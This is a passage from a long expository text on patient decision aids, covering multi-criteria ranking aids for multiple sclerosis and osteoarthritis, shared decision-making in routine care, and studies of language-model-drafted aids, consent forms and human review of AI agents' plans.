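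A Dutch team used this method for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord in which many patients have relapses and partial recoveries. *Patient decision aid based on multi-criteria decision analysis for disease-modifying drugs* (Kremer, Jongen and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that covers 12 drugs and the option of no drug. Because the disease can affect thinking and concentration, the team hoped that a ranking would spare patients some of the effort of choosing.

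The team first held focus groups, where 19 patients identified 34 characteristics of the drugs that mattered to them. It included 27 of these in a survey of 185 patients and 60 neurologists and nurses, then narrowed the list to nine. Each patient picks three to seven of the nine and rates their importance from 0 to 10. The patient then sees the drugs in ranked order, each with a divided bar showing how much each characteristic contributed.

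Some of the scores behind the bars are better supported than others, but the bars don't show this. For safety, the team set the scores by rule. The oldest first-line drugs (those that doctors try first) got 0.9, newer first-line drugs 0.8, and second-line drugs 0.6, with one exception that depended on a virus test. The trials reported too little about effects on brain scans to separate the first-line drugs, so the team gave them all the score of the one drug with adequate data. These judgements may be sensible, and two neurologists checked them, but a patient looking at the ranking sees only the total.

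Missing evidence causes a more serious problem. A drug scored 0 on a benefit either if trials had found no significant difference from placebo or if there were no usable data. If no trial in the invented example had measured how Drug B affects relapses, its score of 0.7 for that benefit would become 0. Its total would fall from 0.61 to 0.26, and it would drop from first place to last without any new evidence against it. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that lack of evidence is not the same as lack of effect, and suggest filling some of the gaps with observational studies or expert opinion.

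A total also lets an option's strengths make up for any weakness. Suppose the patient dreads the infusions that Drug B requires and scores it 0 for ease of use. Its total falls only to 0.53, almost level with Drug A and still higher than the total for taking no drug. If she would refuse infusions whatever the benefit, the aid should remove Drug B from the list, because no finite weight can represent an absolute refusal.

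The ranking can also change what patients learn. In most aids, the reader goes through every option before weighing them, but in the multiple sclerosis aid, reading about each drug is optional and comes after the rating exercise. Kremer and colleagues say that this may reduce how much patients learn about all the treatments, and that the aid may not meet every IPDAS criterion.

The team tested the prototype for comprehension with 13 patients and four health professionals. Most of the patients needed extra explanation from the interviewer to fully understand the results. One said the ranking alone was not enough to make a choice, so the developers let users select three drugs and compare their characteristics side by side. The method seems most useful this way, with the formula reducing 13 options to a shortlist and the patient then reading a table about as small as the one in an ordinary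 aid. But a drug that scores badly because of missing data may never reach the shortlist.

### When the weights are unstable

The calculation also depends on patients giving higher ratings to what matters more to them, and many don't. In the multiple sclerosis tests, most patients rated all their chosen characteristics the same or nearly the same, usually a 9 or 10. The team considered methods that force people to compare characteristics, such as dividing a fixed number of points among them. Dividing points had worked better than plain ratings in Witteman and colleagues' colon cancer experiment. But the neurologists and the decision-aid expert thought such methods too demanding for these patients, and the developers kept the ratings.

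Moreton, Salkeld and colleagues (2022) found something similar in a larger study, *The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid*. They put an aid for osteoarthritis of the knee and hip on an Australian website. It covered 20 treatments, from strength training to joint replacement. In the short version, 120 people (13.5%) gave every outcome the maximum rating. The longer version had sliders for the weights, all starting at 0.5, and 49 people (27.3%) never moved any slider.

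The people who left the sliders alone spent about three minutes on those screens, compared with almost six for the others once the researchers removed two extreme cases. That suggests they were rushing. Yet they rated the tool easier to use than the others did, and no less useful. A developer relying on satisfaction ratings would therefore not have noticed that the ranking contained no information about these users' values.

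Giving all criteria equal weight can reverse a ranking. If the patient in the example rates all three criteria at 10, each gets a weight of one third. Taking no drug then scores 0.67, Drug A 0.60 and Drug B 0.57, which reverses the earlier order. The computer calculates the same scores whether she cares equally about relapses, safety and convenience or meant only that all three are important.

With equal weights, the outcome also depends on how the developer divided up the criteria. The short osteoarthritis aid lists pain, function and stiffness separately, along with mild side effects, serious side effects, speed of action and cost. Someone who gives all seven a 10 puts three sevenths of the weight on symptoms. She also rates mild side effects as important as serious ones, which very few people believe. Kremer and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by merging overlapping items.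 For example, they combined how a patient takes a drug, how often, and for how long into "ease of use".

A developer could at least warn the patient when a small change in her weights would change the ranking. In the example, if the weights on safety and ease of use stay in the ratio 3 to 2 while the weight on relapses varies, Drug B ranks first when the relapse weight is above about 0.41, and taking no drug ranks first when it is below. It would help a patient whose relapse weight is 0.5 to know that she is fairly near that threshold. The osteoarthritis aid let people do an informal version of this check by moving the sliders and watching the scores change. Average weights hardly changed across the three screens where people could adjust them, but those averages include people who never moved the sliders.

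Results on usefulness were mixed. In the longer version, 38.5% said the aid had changed their view of treatment, and 48.4% thought it would improve their decisions. But of the 1,158 people who agreed to take part, 625 finished the short version and only 180 finished the long one. Those who gave up probably liked the aid less. Older people found it harder to use. Moreton and colleagues did not know which treatments people went on to have.

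The aid's developers had also cut the list of outcomes from 12 to 9. They dropped recovery time partly because good estimates would be hard to find or didn't apply to everyone. In the earlier example, recovery time changed which choice was right for the shop owner. The more treatments an aid covers, the fewer outcomes will have data for all of them, so adding options can make the description of each one less complete.

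### Decisions in sequence

Many treatment decisions are first steps. A patient who tries exercise for her knee can still have the operation later, but once she has the operation, she can't get her old joint back. This makes exercise somewhat more attractive than its immediate results suggest, because it gives her time to find out how she responds. A ranking that treats the two as mutually exclusive omits this advantage.

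People also combine treatments. The osteoarthritis aid ranks 20 treatments separately, but a patient can do strength training and also take a painkiller. Twenty treatments allow 2²⁰ possible combinations, or just over a million, including no treatment. Most would make no medical sense, but somebody has to decide which ones do. The smoking aid handled this by adding only the two combinations that seemed worth considering.

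Developers have mostly handled sequences of decisions by supporting one decision at a time. The multiple sclerosis aid originally asked patients whether they were eligible for first-line or second-line drugs. They couldn't answer, so the team instead asked whether they would accept a higher risk of severe side effects for a more effective drug. The aid then ranks drugs for the next decision but doesn't compare courses of treatment, such as starting with a milder drug and switching if the disease gets worse. With 12 drugs, there are already 12 × 11 = 132 possible sequences of two different drugs.

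Deciding one step at a time works reasonably well if the patient can revisit the decision and the first choice leaves later ones open. Physiotherapists in the bronchiectasis study thought that explaining several techniques at the first appointment would make switching quicker later, because patients would already know the alternatives. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in that setting.

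Sometimes a decision aid compares treatments without covering how to find the cause of the symptoms. Gheondea-Eladi describes an aid on whether to take antibiotics for a sore throat. The right treatment depends on the cause, but the aid neither explained how to find the cause nor said that finding it was impossible or too expensive. Of the 20 aids, 15 did not discuss the cause of the symptoms and two did. For many of those decisions the doctor will already have made a diagnosis, but otherwise a patient may be comparing treatments before she knows which illness she has.

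Duration matters as well. Gheondea-Eladi warns against giving one-year results for a contraceptive that most women take for five to ten years. If 1 in 100 women using a method become pregnant in a year, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of pregnancy over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. In practice the yearly risk may rise or fall, and a one-year study can't show which.

### Patients with several illnesses

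A developer needs many more tables to cover patients who have other illnesses. If five conditions can each be present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of patient. An 18-cell table for each kind would mean 576 cells, and trials may have enrolled few people with some of the combinations. Many patients do have other illnesses; about two thirds of people who used the longer osteoarthritis aid reported at least one other diagnosis, most often back pain or high blood pressure.

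The multiple sclerosis aid deals with this by asking about other illnesses, current medicines, pregnancy and plans to have children, then removing unsuitable drugs. This makes the list shorter and safer, but the aid doesn't show how another illness changes the benefits of the remaining drugs.

The filter also depends on patients answering the medical questions correctly, and both patients and professionals said these questions were hard. The team proposed that a neurologist or nurse answer them first, or give the patient a written summary to copy from. A neurologist pointed out that clinicians would need to see what the filter had done, so the developers added a page listing the patient's answers and every drug the aid had removed because of them. With that page, the aid discloses omitted options better than most of the aids Gheondea-Eladi examined. The developers tested whether people understood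 these features, but not whether patients with several illnesses made better decisions.

### Rare diseases and old evidence

A rare disease may have few treatment options and still lack good data on them. Suppose doctors have given a treatment to 30 people and none had a serious complication. The true complication rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10, because when an event has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n. A decision aid could print both "0 in 30" and "up to about 1 in 10", but it could not honestly print estimates as narrow as the ones patients get for a common operation.

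Such an aid can still state the decision, describe the options and ask what matters to the patient. Gheondea-Eladi recommends separating what researchers have studied and found ineffective, what they have studied with conflicting results, and what they have never studied. This separation would help with common diseases too. The drawback is the aversion to vague probabilities that Bonner and colleagues described, since all the options for a patient with a rare disease may have vague probabilities.

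Even good evidence goes out of date, and many aids have no stated update policy. Gheondea-Eladi's sample included aids dated 2010 and 2011 and others updated in 2016. Aids with many options are especially hard to maintain, because a new treatment needs a score on every criterion and may change the rank of all the others.

The multiple sclerosis aid was already partly out of date when its prototype was published in April 2021. The team had last searched for evidence on the drugs' main effects in June 2017, the Dutch neurologists' society had issued an updated guideline that the aid did not yet reflect, and more drugs were on the way. Because the aid is online, a correction would reach every user immediately. But Kremer and colleagues say someone must first monitor the research and change the scores, and that arrangements for this still had to be set up.

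## Decision aids in routine care

Researchers running a trial make sure that patients get the decision aid, but in an ordinary clinic a doctor or nurse has to remember that the aid exists, find it, hand it over and leave time to talk about it. Researchers have studied how often this happens and what difference it makes by recording consultations, interviewing doctors and patients, and comparing surgery rates with and without aids.

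### How observers score a consultation

Observers often score recorded consultations with a scale called OPTION (Observing Patient Involvement). The longer version lists 12 things a clinician can do, such as pointing out that there is a decision to make, exploring the patient's concerns and offering her chances to ask questions. An observer rates each from 0 (the clinician didn't do it) to 4 (the clinician did it very well). The total is then

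score = (sum of the 12 ratings / 12) × 25

which runs from 0 to 100 in steps of about 2.08. A doctor who gets a 2 on every item scores 50.

Ratings like these depend on judgement, so researchers usually have two people score each transcript. In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, agreement between coders ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. For *Shared decision-making and behaviour change collide*, two coders first rated 20 transcripts separately, then compared their scores and wrote rules for scoring the rest. A shorter version of the scale has five items and a maximum of 20 points, which researchers also convert to a score out of 100.

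A visit may include several decisions, and the score depends on which one the observers pick. Observers using the 12-item version choose the decision in which the clinician involved the patient most, according to *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care*. This favors clinicians. *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Dutch Breast Cancer Surveillance Decision Aid* took a stricter approach and scored each of the aid's four decisions separately.

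OPTION measures what the clinician does, so a doctor who clearly explains a wrong probability could still score well. But patients' ratings can be very generous. In *Communication competences of multiple sclerosis neurologists during advance care planning conversations*, a 2026 study of neurologists discussing future care with people who have multiple sclerosis, patients rated the general communication at 92.4 out of 100 on average. Observers gave the same kind of conversation a mean OPTION score of 48.4. The two scales measure different things, but patients can rate a conversation highly even when the doctor left out half of the behaviours OPTION lists or did them all only moderately well.

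### Lung-cancer screening and the Medicare rule

Yearly CT scans reduce deaths from lung cancer among heavy smokers, but they also cause false alarms that can lead to invasive procedures. Since 2015, Medicare, the American public insurer mainly for people over 65, has paid for this screening only if patients have a counselling and shared decision-making visit. The current rule, in CMS's *Lung Cancer Screening with Low Dose Computed Tomography (LDCT)* (2022), covers people aged 50 to 77 who have no symptoms, have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 20 years, and still smoke or stopped within the last 15 years. Before their first scan, patients must have a visit that includes at least one decision aid and is documented in their records.

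Brenner and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Shared Decision Making for Lung Cancer Screening*, searched a large database of recorded visits and found 14 conversations about starting lung cancer screening. The mean OPTION score was 6 out of 100, and the highest was 17. Every doctor recommended screening, and they said almost nothing about false positives or about finding cancers that would never have caused harm. On average, the visits lasted 13 minutes and the doctors spent 59 seconds discussing screening. The longest discussion took 2 minutes and 19 seconds. Brenner and colleagues found no sign that anyone used a decision aid.

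In the trials, using an aid during the visit added about a minute and a half, which would have more than doubled the time these doctors spent on the subject.

Even if these 14 conversations were a random sample, finding no aids in them would still be consistent with aids being used in up to about one in five such visits, by the 3/n rule for events that never occurred. The study is also not a clean test of the Medicare rule, because the recordings began in April 2014, ten months before the rule took effect, and only seven of the patients had Medicare. It does show that a group of doctors could recommend a scan with serious trade-offs and barely mention them.

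Other evidence also suggests that shared decision-making about lung cancer screening needs improvement. For *Patient and Clinician Perspectives on Shared Decision-making in Early Adopting Lung Cancer*, Wiener, Koppelman and colleagues (2018) interviewed 36 clinicians and 49 patients at four screening programmes. I.M. Matters (2018), a publication for internists, summarised the results as showing room for improvement. James Goodwin and colleagues, quoted in The ASCO Post, concluded that clinicians had not adopted the required visit. The introduction to *Previsit Preparation for Shared Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Screening in Primary Care* (2025) still described good shared decisions about lung screening as rare, though it relied on earlier studies.

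The rule may even have done some harm. *The Counseling and Shared Decision-Making Visit for Lung Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that few eligible Americans get screened and that some groups blame the required visit. Goodwin and colleagues also thought that screening rates might be low partly because some doctors couldn't or wouldn't hold the visit. In 2022 Medicare made the requirement easier to meet by letting people other than physicians and similar practitioners hold the visit.

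The rule also requires the clinician to present screening as a real choice and, in the same visit, to counsel the patient on the importance of coming back every year. These requirements are hard to reconcile. A patient should know that screening means yearly scans before she agrees to it, but a doctor who urges her to keep coming has already assumed that she will agree. An entry in the medical record can also show that the visit took place without showing whether anyone mentioned a harm.

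### Fewer operations at Group Health

Group Health, a Washington State health system that both insured and treated its members, went much further than a payment rule. In 2009 it began introducing 12 video aids in six specialties, including some for knee and hip arthritis. According to *Surgeons decrease joint replacement rates, costs*, clinic staff had to watch the videos themselves. The programme's leaders visited each clinic, planned how to fit the aids into its routine, and monitored what happened afterwards.

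*Introducing Decision Aids at Group Health Was Linked to Sharply Lower Hip* (Arterburn, Wellman and colleagues, 2012) compared 9,515 patients aged 45 or older who saw an orthopaedic provider before or after Group Health introduced decision aids. The earlier group came between January 2007 and July 2008, and the later group between January 2009 and mid-July 2010. After adjustment for age, severity and other differences, the later group had 38% fewer knee replacements and 26% fewer hip replacements over six months. Costs were 12% lower for knee patients and 21% lower for hip patients.

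These are large changes, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the aids caused them. Other changes between 2007 and 2010 could have contributed, and Group Health acknowledged that it was reorganising primary care at the time. It also noted that six months is a short follow-up, since some patients may only have postponed surgery.

Only 41% of eligible hip patients and 28% of eligible knee patients received an aid, according to a government report cited by Fierce Healthcare. If knee patients who received the aid would otherwise have been as likely to have surgery as those who didn't, knee replacements would have fallen by 28% even if every recipient had refused the operation. The actual fall was 38%. Surgeons gave the aids mostly to the best candidates for surgery, so 28% isn't a strict limit, but the calculation makes it hard to credit the aids with the whole change.

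*Surgeons decrease joint replacement rates, costs* reports that the fall in joint replacement rates tended to occur among patients who did not get an aid, and attributes it to staff training rather than to the aids. But the way surgeons chose who got the aids could also explain these numbers.

In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 patients have surgery in the earlier period. In the later period, surgeons give the aid to 30 of 100 patients, including 15 of the 20 who are heading for surgery. If the aid has no effect, 15 of those 30 have surgery, and so do 5 of the other 70. The surgery rate among patients without the aid is then 7%, compared with 20% in the earlier period, even though no patient has changed her mind. At Group Health the total also fell, so something did change, but splitting the patients this way can't show whether the videos, the training or something else caused it.

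### More operations in ten other health systems

Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *The Impact Of Decision Aids On Adults Considering Hip Or Knee Surgery*, a study of ten American health systems that used aids between 2012 and 2015. They compared 1,643 patients who had seen an aid with 4,108 patients in the same systems whose practices didn't use aids.

| Had a joint replacement within six months | With an aid | Without an aid | Adjusted odds ratio |
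|---|---|---|---|
| Hip patients | 53.9% | 29.1% | 2.59 |
| Knee patients | 32.4% | 24.4% | 1.77 |

This comparison doesn't establish that the aids persuaded people to have surgery. The group with aids included only patients who had completed surveys both before and after the visit, and people seriously considering an operation are probably more willing to do that. Hurley and colleagues matched patients on age, sex and three other illnesses, but had no data on how long the comparison patients had had arthritis.

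They also couldn't confirm that anyone shared a decision. Some patients watched a DVD before the appointment and others used a tablet in the surgeon's office, and nobody recorded the conversations that followed. Many of the practices earned a fee for each operation, whereas Group Health paid its clinicians a salary with no bonus for doing more procedures, according to Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012).

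Neither study measured whether patients got the treatment that fitted their values, so the fall and the rise in operations don't show whether patients made better decisions.

### What clinicians and patients report

For *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator*, Morse, Reale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 clinicians at four American academic medical centres and showed each one a prototype app that finds a suitable decision aid from inside the patient's electronic record. The clinicians worried about extra clicks, re-entering data already in the record, and documenting the discussion afterwards. Some thought certain aids only repeated what they already told patients, or that their patients had more urgent problems.

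Other clinicians weren't sure they knew enough to use an aid well. One said that you have to know the data yourself and that it changes all the time. Another said that some aids contain information they didn't know. Clinicians also wanted a trusted body, such as a medical society, to vouch for the aid. All 13 had used decision aids before, and ten spent half their time or less treating patients, so busier and less interested colleagues may well see more obstacles.

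Better software could remove some of the clicks, but it would do less about how many clinicians were trained. They learned their work from people who paid little attention to what patients preferred, and Elwyn and colleagues considered this a harder problem than lack of time.

Patients describe different obstacles. In *Co-design of a decision aid for the management of lentigo maligna*, Karponis, Cardamone and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 patients (median age 83) and 18 health professionals. Lentigo maligna is a slow-growing patch of abnormal skin cells that occasionally turns into melanoma. Doctors can cut it out, treat it with a cream or watch it. Patients who had already faced this decision called the condition anything from an "age spot" to "melanoma".

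Most patients had received both spoken and written information, and many found it too much. One said, "I got a leaflet with all the information, but I never read it." Doctors had made the decision for most patients. Some never had a consultation where they could say what they preferred, and some chose to leave the decision to the doctor. Most would have liked to take part but found the options hard to understand and compare.

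Karponis and colleagues went through 20 versions of their decision aid. Clinicians liked a flowchart of the options, but several patients couldn't follow it, so the team removed it. The team also replaced a table with short passages of text. That change may have been right for these patients, though Trevena and colleagues found that older adults generally understand plain tables well. Karponis and colleagues asked people for their opinions of the aid but did not test whether it improved decisions.

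A patient can also read and understand the leaflet but still say nothing, even though she would count as a success on a knowledge test. In *Knowledge is not power for patients*, Joseph-Williams, Elwyn and Edwards (2014) reviewed patients' reports of what stops them taking part in decisions. They concluded that many people can't take part, rather than choosing not to, and that knowledge isn't enough for a patient who doesn't feel entitled to use it.

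### Unused aids or missing conversations

One explanation for these findings is that decision aids work but patients don't get them. The lung-screening recordings fit this, as does Group Health, where most eligible patients went without an aid despite a major effort by the organisation. If so, the remedy is mostly to get aids to patients, by putting them in the record, prompting doctors or posting them to patients. Group Health did reach more patients over time. By 2013, more than 65% of its patients having elective surgery received an aid, it reported in a paper for the National Academy of Medicine (2013).

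The other explanation is that an aid's effect depends on a clinician who invites questions and can correct misunderstandings. Suppose the woman with the painful knee reads that 5 to 10 in 100 artificial joints need replacing within ten years, and takes it to mean that hers will last five to ten years. The leaflet alone can't correct her. A surgeon who asked what she understood from the numbers would probably notice the mistake, but there isn't time to ask if the whole discussion lasts 59 seconds.

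Patients seem able to learn from a decision aid without much conversation. The Australians who got a bowel-screening aid in the post learned a lot from it without a consultation. Conversation seems more likely to matter afterwards, when the patient has to say what she wants and the doctor has to take it into account. The chest-pain trial, in which choices changed more than knowledge did, is weak evidence for this because it didn't separate the effect of the aid from that of the conversation.

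Both explanations are probably partly right, and delivery is the easier problem to fix. In 2018, Légaré and colleagues published a Cochrane review, *Interventions for increasing the use of shared decision making by healthcare professionals*, which covered 87 studies of efforts aimed at clinicians, patients or both. They could not tell whether any of these efforts worked, because the certainty of the evidence was low or very low. A more informative trial would assign some clinics to use aids, some to train their clinicians, some to do both and some to do neither. It would record the consultations and ask patients afterwards what they had understood and whether they had said what they wanted.

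## Experiments in which people judge plans and advice written by AI

Decision aids are slow to write, and the multiple sclerosis aid was already partly out of date when it appeared. A program that drafts aids could speed up the work and cover decisions that have no aid yet, but patients would depend on the program for the facts. Researchers have tested such drafts, mostly by asking doctors to rate them. Others have studied plan review directly, by showing people an AI plan that may contain a mistake and recording what they do with it.

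### Turning a computed strategy into instructions

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, use the term "decision aid" for something different from the aids patients get. Their method works out a good strategy for making a certain kind of decision and then tells people how to follow it. It has five steps:

1. A researcher describes the decision as a series of chances to look something up, each at a cost, followed by a choice.
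2. A program finds, by repeated trial and error, the rule for what to look up next that leads to the best choices on average, after subtracting the cost of looking.
3. A second program fits a logical formula to examples of that rule in use.
4. A third program rearranges the formula into a procedure with words like "until" and "next".
5. A dictionary written for the task replaces the formula's terms with ordinary English.

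For planning a road trip, the fourth step produced a formula that reads roughly as follows:

look up [an unseen item that is furthest away] UNTIL [all the end points are seen OR the last value was the best possible]

After the fifth step, this became advice to look up the most distant hotels first and to stop after checking them all or finding the lowest possible price.

An earlier version of the method stopped after the third step and gave people a flowchart for checking each possible move. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues gave 21 people the flowchart and another 21 a short written procedure for the same strategy, and asked them to follow it exactly. Agreement with the strategy averaged 85.2% with the procedure and 68.8% with the flowchart. People using the procedure were also faster (21.0 seconds compared with 31.6). The researchers wrote the procedure by hand, so the experiment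 tested the format, not the program that generates the text.

The second experiment used generated instructions, which people were free to ignore. Its 109 participants planned road trips and chose between three mortgages. Each mortgage had three hidden interest rates, for the first year, the next five years and the final 25 years, and participants could uncover three of the nine rates. The advice was to uncover the long-term rates first. People with the advice chose the cheapest mortgage in 80.7% of trials and people without it in 46.8%, while guessing would give 33%. In the road trip task, the advice raised the average score from 237.4 to 276.3 points, even though agreement with the recommended strategy was only about 50%.

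The method can clearly help people look in the right place. But its advice is only as good as the description of the decision in the first step. The best mortgage in the experiment had rates that fell over time, averaging 2.5%, then 1.5%, then 0.5%. The worst had the same rates in the opposite order. Adding up the yearly rates, and ignoring the fact that the debt shrinks as people repay it, gives:

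falling rates, 31 years = 2.5 + 5 × 1.5 + 25 × 0.5 = 22.5

rising rates, 31 years = 0.5 + 5 × 1.5 + 25 × 2.5 = 70.5

Someone who plans to sell the house and repay the loan after six years needs to add only the first two terms of each sum. The total is then 10 for falling rates and 8 for rising rates, so the rising-rate mortgage, which was the worst in the experiment, is the best for her. The instructions would lead her to the wrong one because they rest on an unstated assumption that she will keep the loan for 31 years.

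Becker and colleagues also tried several wordings and kept the one that people followed most often. That makes sense if the strategy is right, but a patient decision aid is meant to help people choose by their own values. The experiments couldn't show whether participants understood why the strategy worked or just did as they were told.

### Decision aids and consent forms drafted by language models

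*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* tested decision aids written by a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. The aids were for juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that causes long-lasting joint inflammation in children. Rheumatologists rated the drafts for 10 cases on a scale where 1 means unacceptable, 2 acceptable and 3 excellent. The drafts did best on safety, which averaged 2.3, and on acknowledging what the patient had said, but factual consistency averaged only 1.7. A patient may well trust a text more if it responds to her concerns, even when some of its facts are wrong.

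Models have done better at describing operations for consent forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, reports that ChatGPT-3.5 described six procedures more completely and accurately than surgeons' documents did. GPT-4 rewrote forms from 15 American academic medical centres and lowered their median reading level from grade 13.9 (university level) to grade 8.9.

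However, easier text can be less accurate or describe risks less well. The review describes a Korean study of liver surgery in which a model shortened the sentences in consent documents and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the new descriptions of risk lower. In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, eight plastic surgeons rated three chatbots' answers to 40 questions about rebuilding a breast with tissue from the abdomen. Gemini wrote at the simplest reading level, but its answers were less accurate.

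The usual measures of readability can't detect this problem. A common one, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula gives "Infection is rare" a much better score than "About 1 in 100 new joints become infected, and the risk is higher for people with diabetes." It does not measure whether a sentence is true or what it leaves out.

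Few studies have tested whether patients understand more. According to the review of surgical consent, none of the document studies it describes showed better comprehension, better decisions or safer care. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* found 33 studies of language models in consent, 21 of them cross-sectional, meaning they took measurements at a single point in time. *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) aimed to judge a model's consent forms by how readable, understandable and actionable they were, which are again properties of the document.

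Studies that involve readers often rely on self-reports. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of participants said they understood a cancer trial better after reading a summary by GPT-4. The model made errors when it went beyond the text of the consent form. It also wrote multiple-choice questions to check patients' understanding, an approach also discussed in *AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025). These questions could save researchers work, but if the model overlooks a risk in the summary, it may also overlook it in the test, and a patient could then get full marks without learning of that risk.

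*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, by Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, cites some stronger evidence from a randomized trial. Information from language models was about as good as information from doctors, and it improved patients' understanding of what they needed to know for consent. The paper also notes that no regulator had yet approved a consent tool of this kind for the market.

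A model could also help with values. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose that the patient first talk to her doctor about her goals, then discuss the options with a model at home for as long as she likes. The model would write a report on her questions, her concerns and anything she seemed not to understand, and the doctor would go through it with her before she consents. This might help patients who are afraid of wasting the doctor's time with trivial questions, and the doctor would know what to talk about in a short appointment. But the proposal is a philosophical argument, and nobody has tested it as a whole. If the model gave a wrong figure and the patient accepted it, the report might list no concern for the doctor to follow up.

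### Reviewing an agent's plan

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a booking system or a bank's payment service, so that it can act as well as write. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent that first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers formed four groups by varying whether people could change the plan and whether they could intervene while the agent carried it out.

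People involved in planning could add, delete, edit or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. People in a pilot study had rated three tasks as riskier: exchanging currency, paying a credit card and booking a television repair. The other three were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

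He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole task in all the necessary detail. The plans for the three riskier tasks all had flaws, and the other three plans were perfect. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or the execution to give a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or a correct result, or distrusted a flawed plan or an incorrect result.

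| | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Average plan score (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the result* | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Actions exactly matching the model answer | 53% | 46% | 46% | 48% |
| Correct result | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

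*Leaves out cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

He and colleagues expected involvement in either stage to improve both trust and results, but the data supported none of their four hypotheses. The averages combine tasks with very different results, so the next table gives the share of correct results for each task.

| Task | Original plan score | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
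|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

User involvement helped in two tasks. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step and the agent could take only one action per step. When the plan wasn't edited, the agent always missed a transaction. Some participants noticed and split the step, which raised the success rate from zero to a little over 10%. In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could intervene during execution sometimes caught this.

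Involving people in planning also lowered the average plan score for the television repair and for all three tasks that started with perfect plans. The share of correctly set alarms fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not intervene later. Participants had instructions, an example and a list of the available actions, but they did not know exactly how the agent would interpret their changes to a plan that already worked.

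The currency flaw is an example of an expertise gap that has little to do with the subject of the decision. Buying euros and selling dollars is easy to understand, but to spot the mistake, participants had to remember that the agent would turn each main step into a single action. The tutorial explained this, but most participants who could have fixed the plan didn't.

### Trust in flawed plans

A score of about 50% for calibrated trust in the plan is what a person would get by trusting every plan without reading it, because three of the six original plans were perfect and three were flawed. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right. One participant wrote of the planning stage, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

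The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan scored only 3, but the agent got the right result from it 78% of the time without any help, so participants who trusted it to work were usually right. For the trip to Japan, most people rightly trusted a perfect plan, but the agent then almost always booked the wrong thing. Across the study, about a third of perfect plans led to wrong results, so even an expert reader of plans would have missed many failures.

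People judged results a little better than plans. In the group with no involvement, only 11% distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted the outcome after the agent had carried it out. Seeing the outcome seems to have helped, but with a real bank account the money would already have moved by then.

People who worked on the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution increased the effort they reported. They were less confident than people who had only watched, but their trust was no better calibrated. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants tended to trust the agent more and were slightly worse at judging its results.

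The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model in 2025, and newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes. The remaining mistakes might not be easier to find, though, because someone who has approved fifty good plans in a row may read the next one less carefully. The bonuses of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result also gave participants much less reason to be careful than a real payment of $12,000 would.

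### Supervising agents in other settings

In He and colleagues' study, people could change a plan but saw no alternatives. Commercial agents leave even more to the user, who has to decide what to ask for and when to step in. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) reports on 31 people new to agents who used two commercial products, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They mostly succeeded, because the researchers had chosen easy tasks. But the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication and relied on users' trust before giving them a reason for it. Users also had wrong ideas of what the agents could do. The study had no comparison group and wasn't designed to count how many errors people caught.

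Giving supervisors more text to check doesn't necessarily give them more control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and concentrate on those answers, or to look at borderline cases. They had enough expertise to grade the tests themselves but lacked time and an idea of where to look. The workshops collected opinions and designs, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

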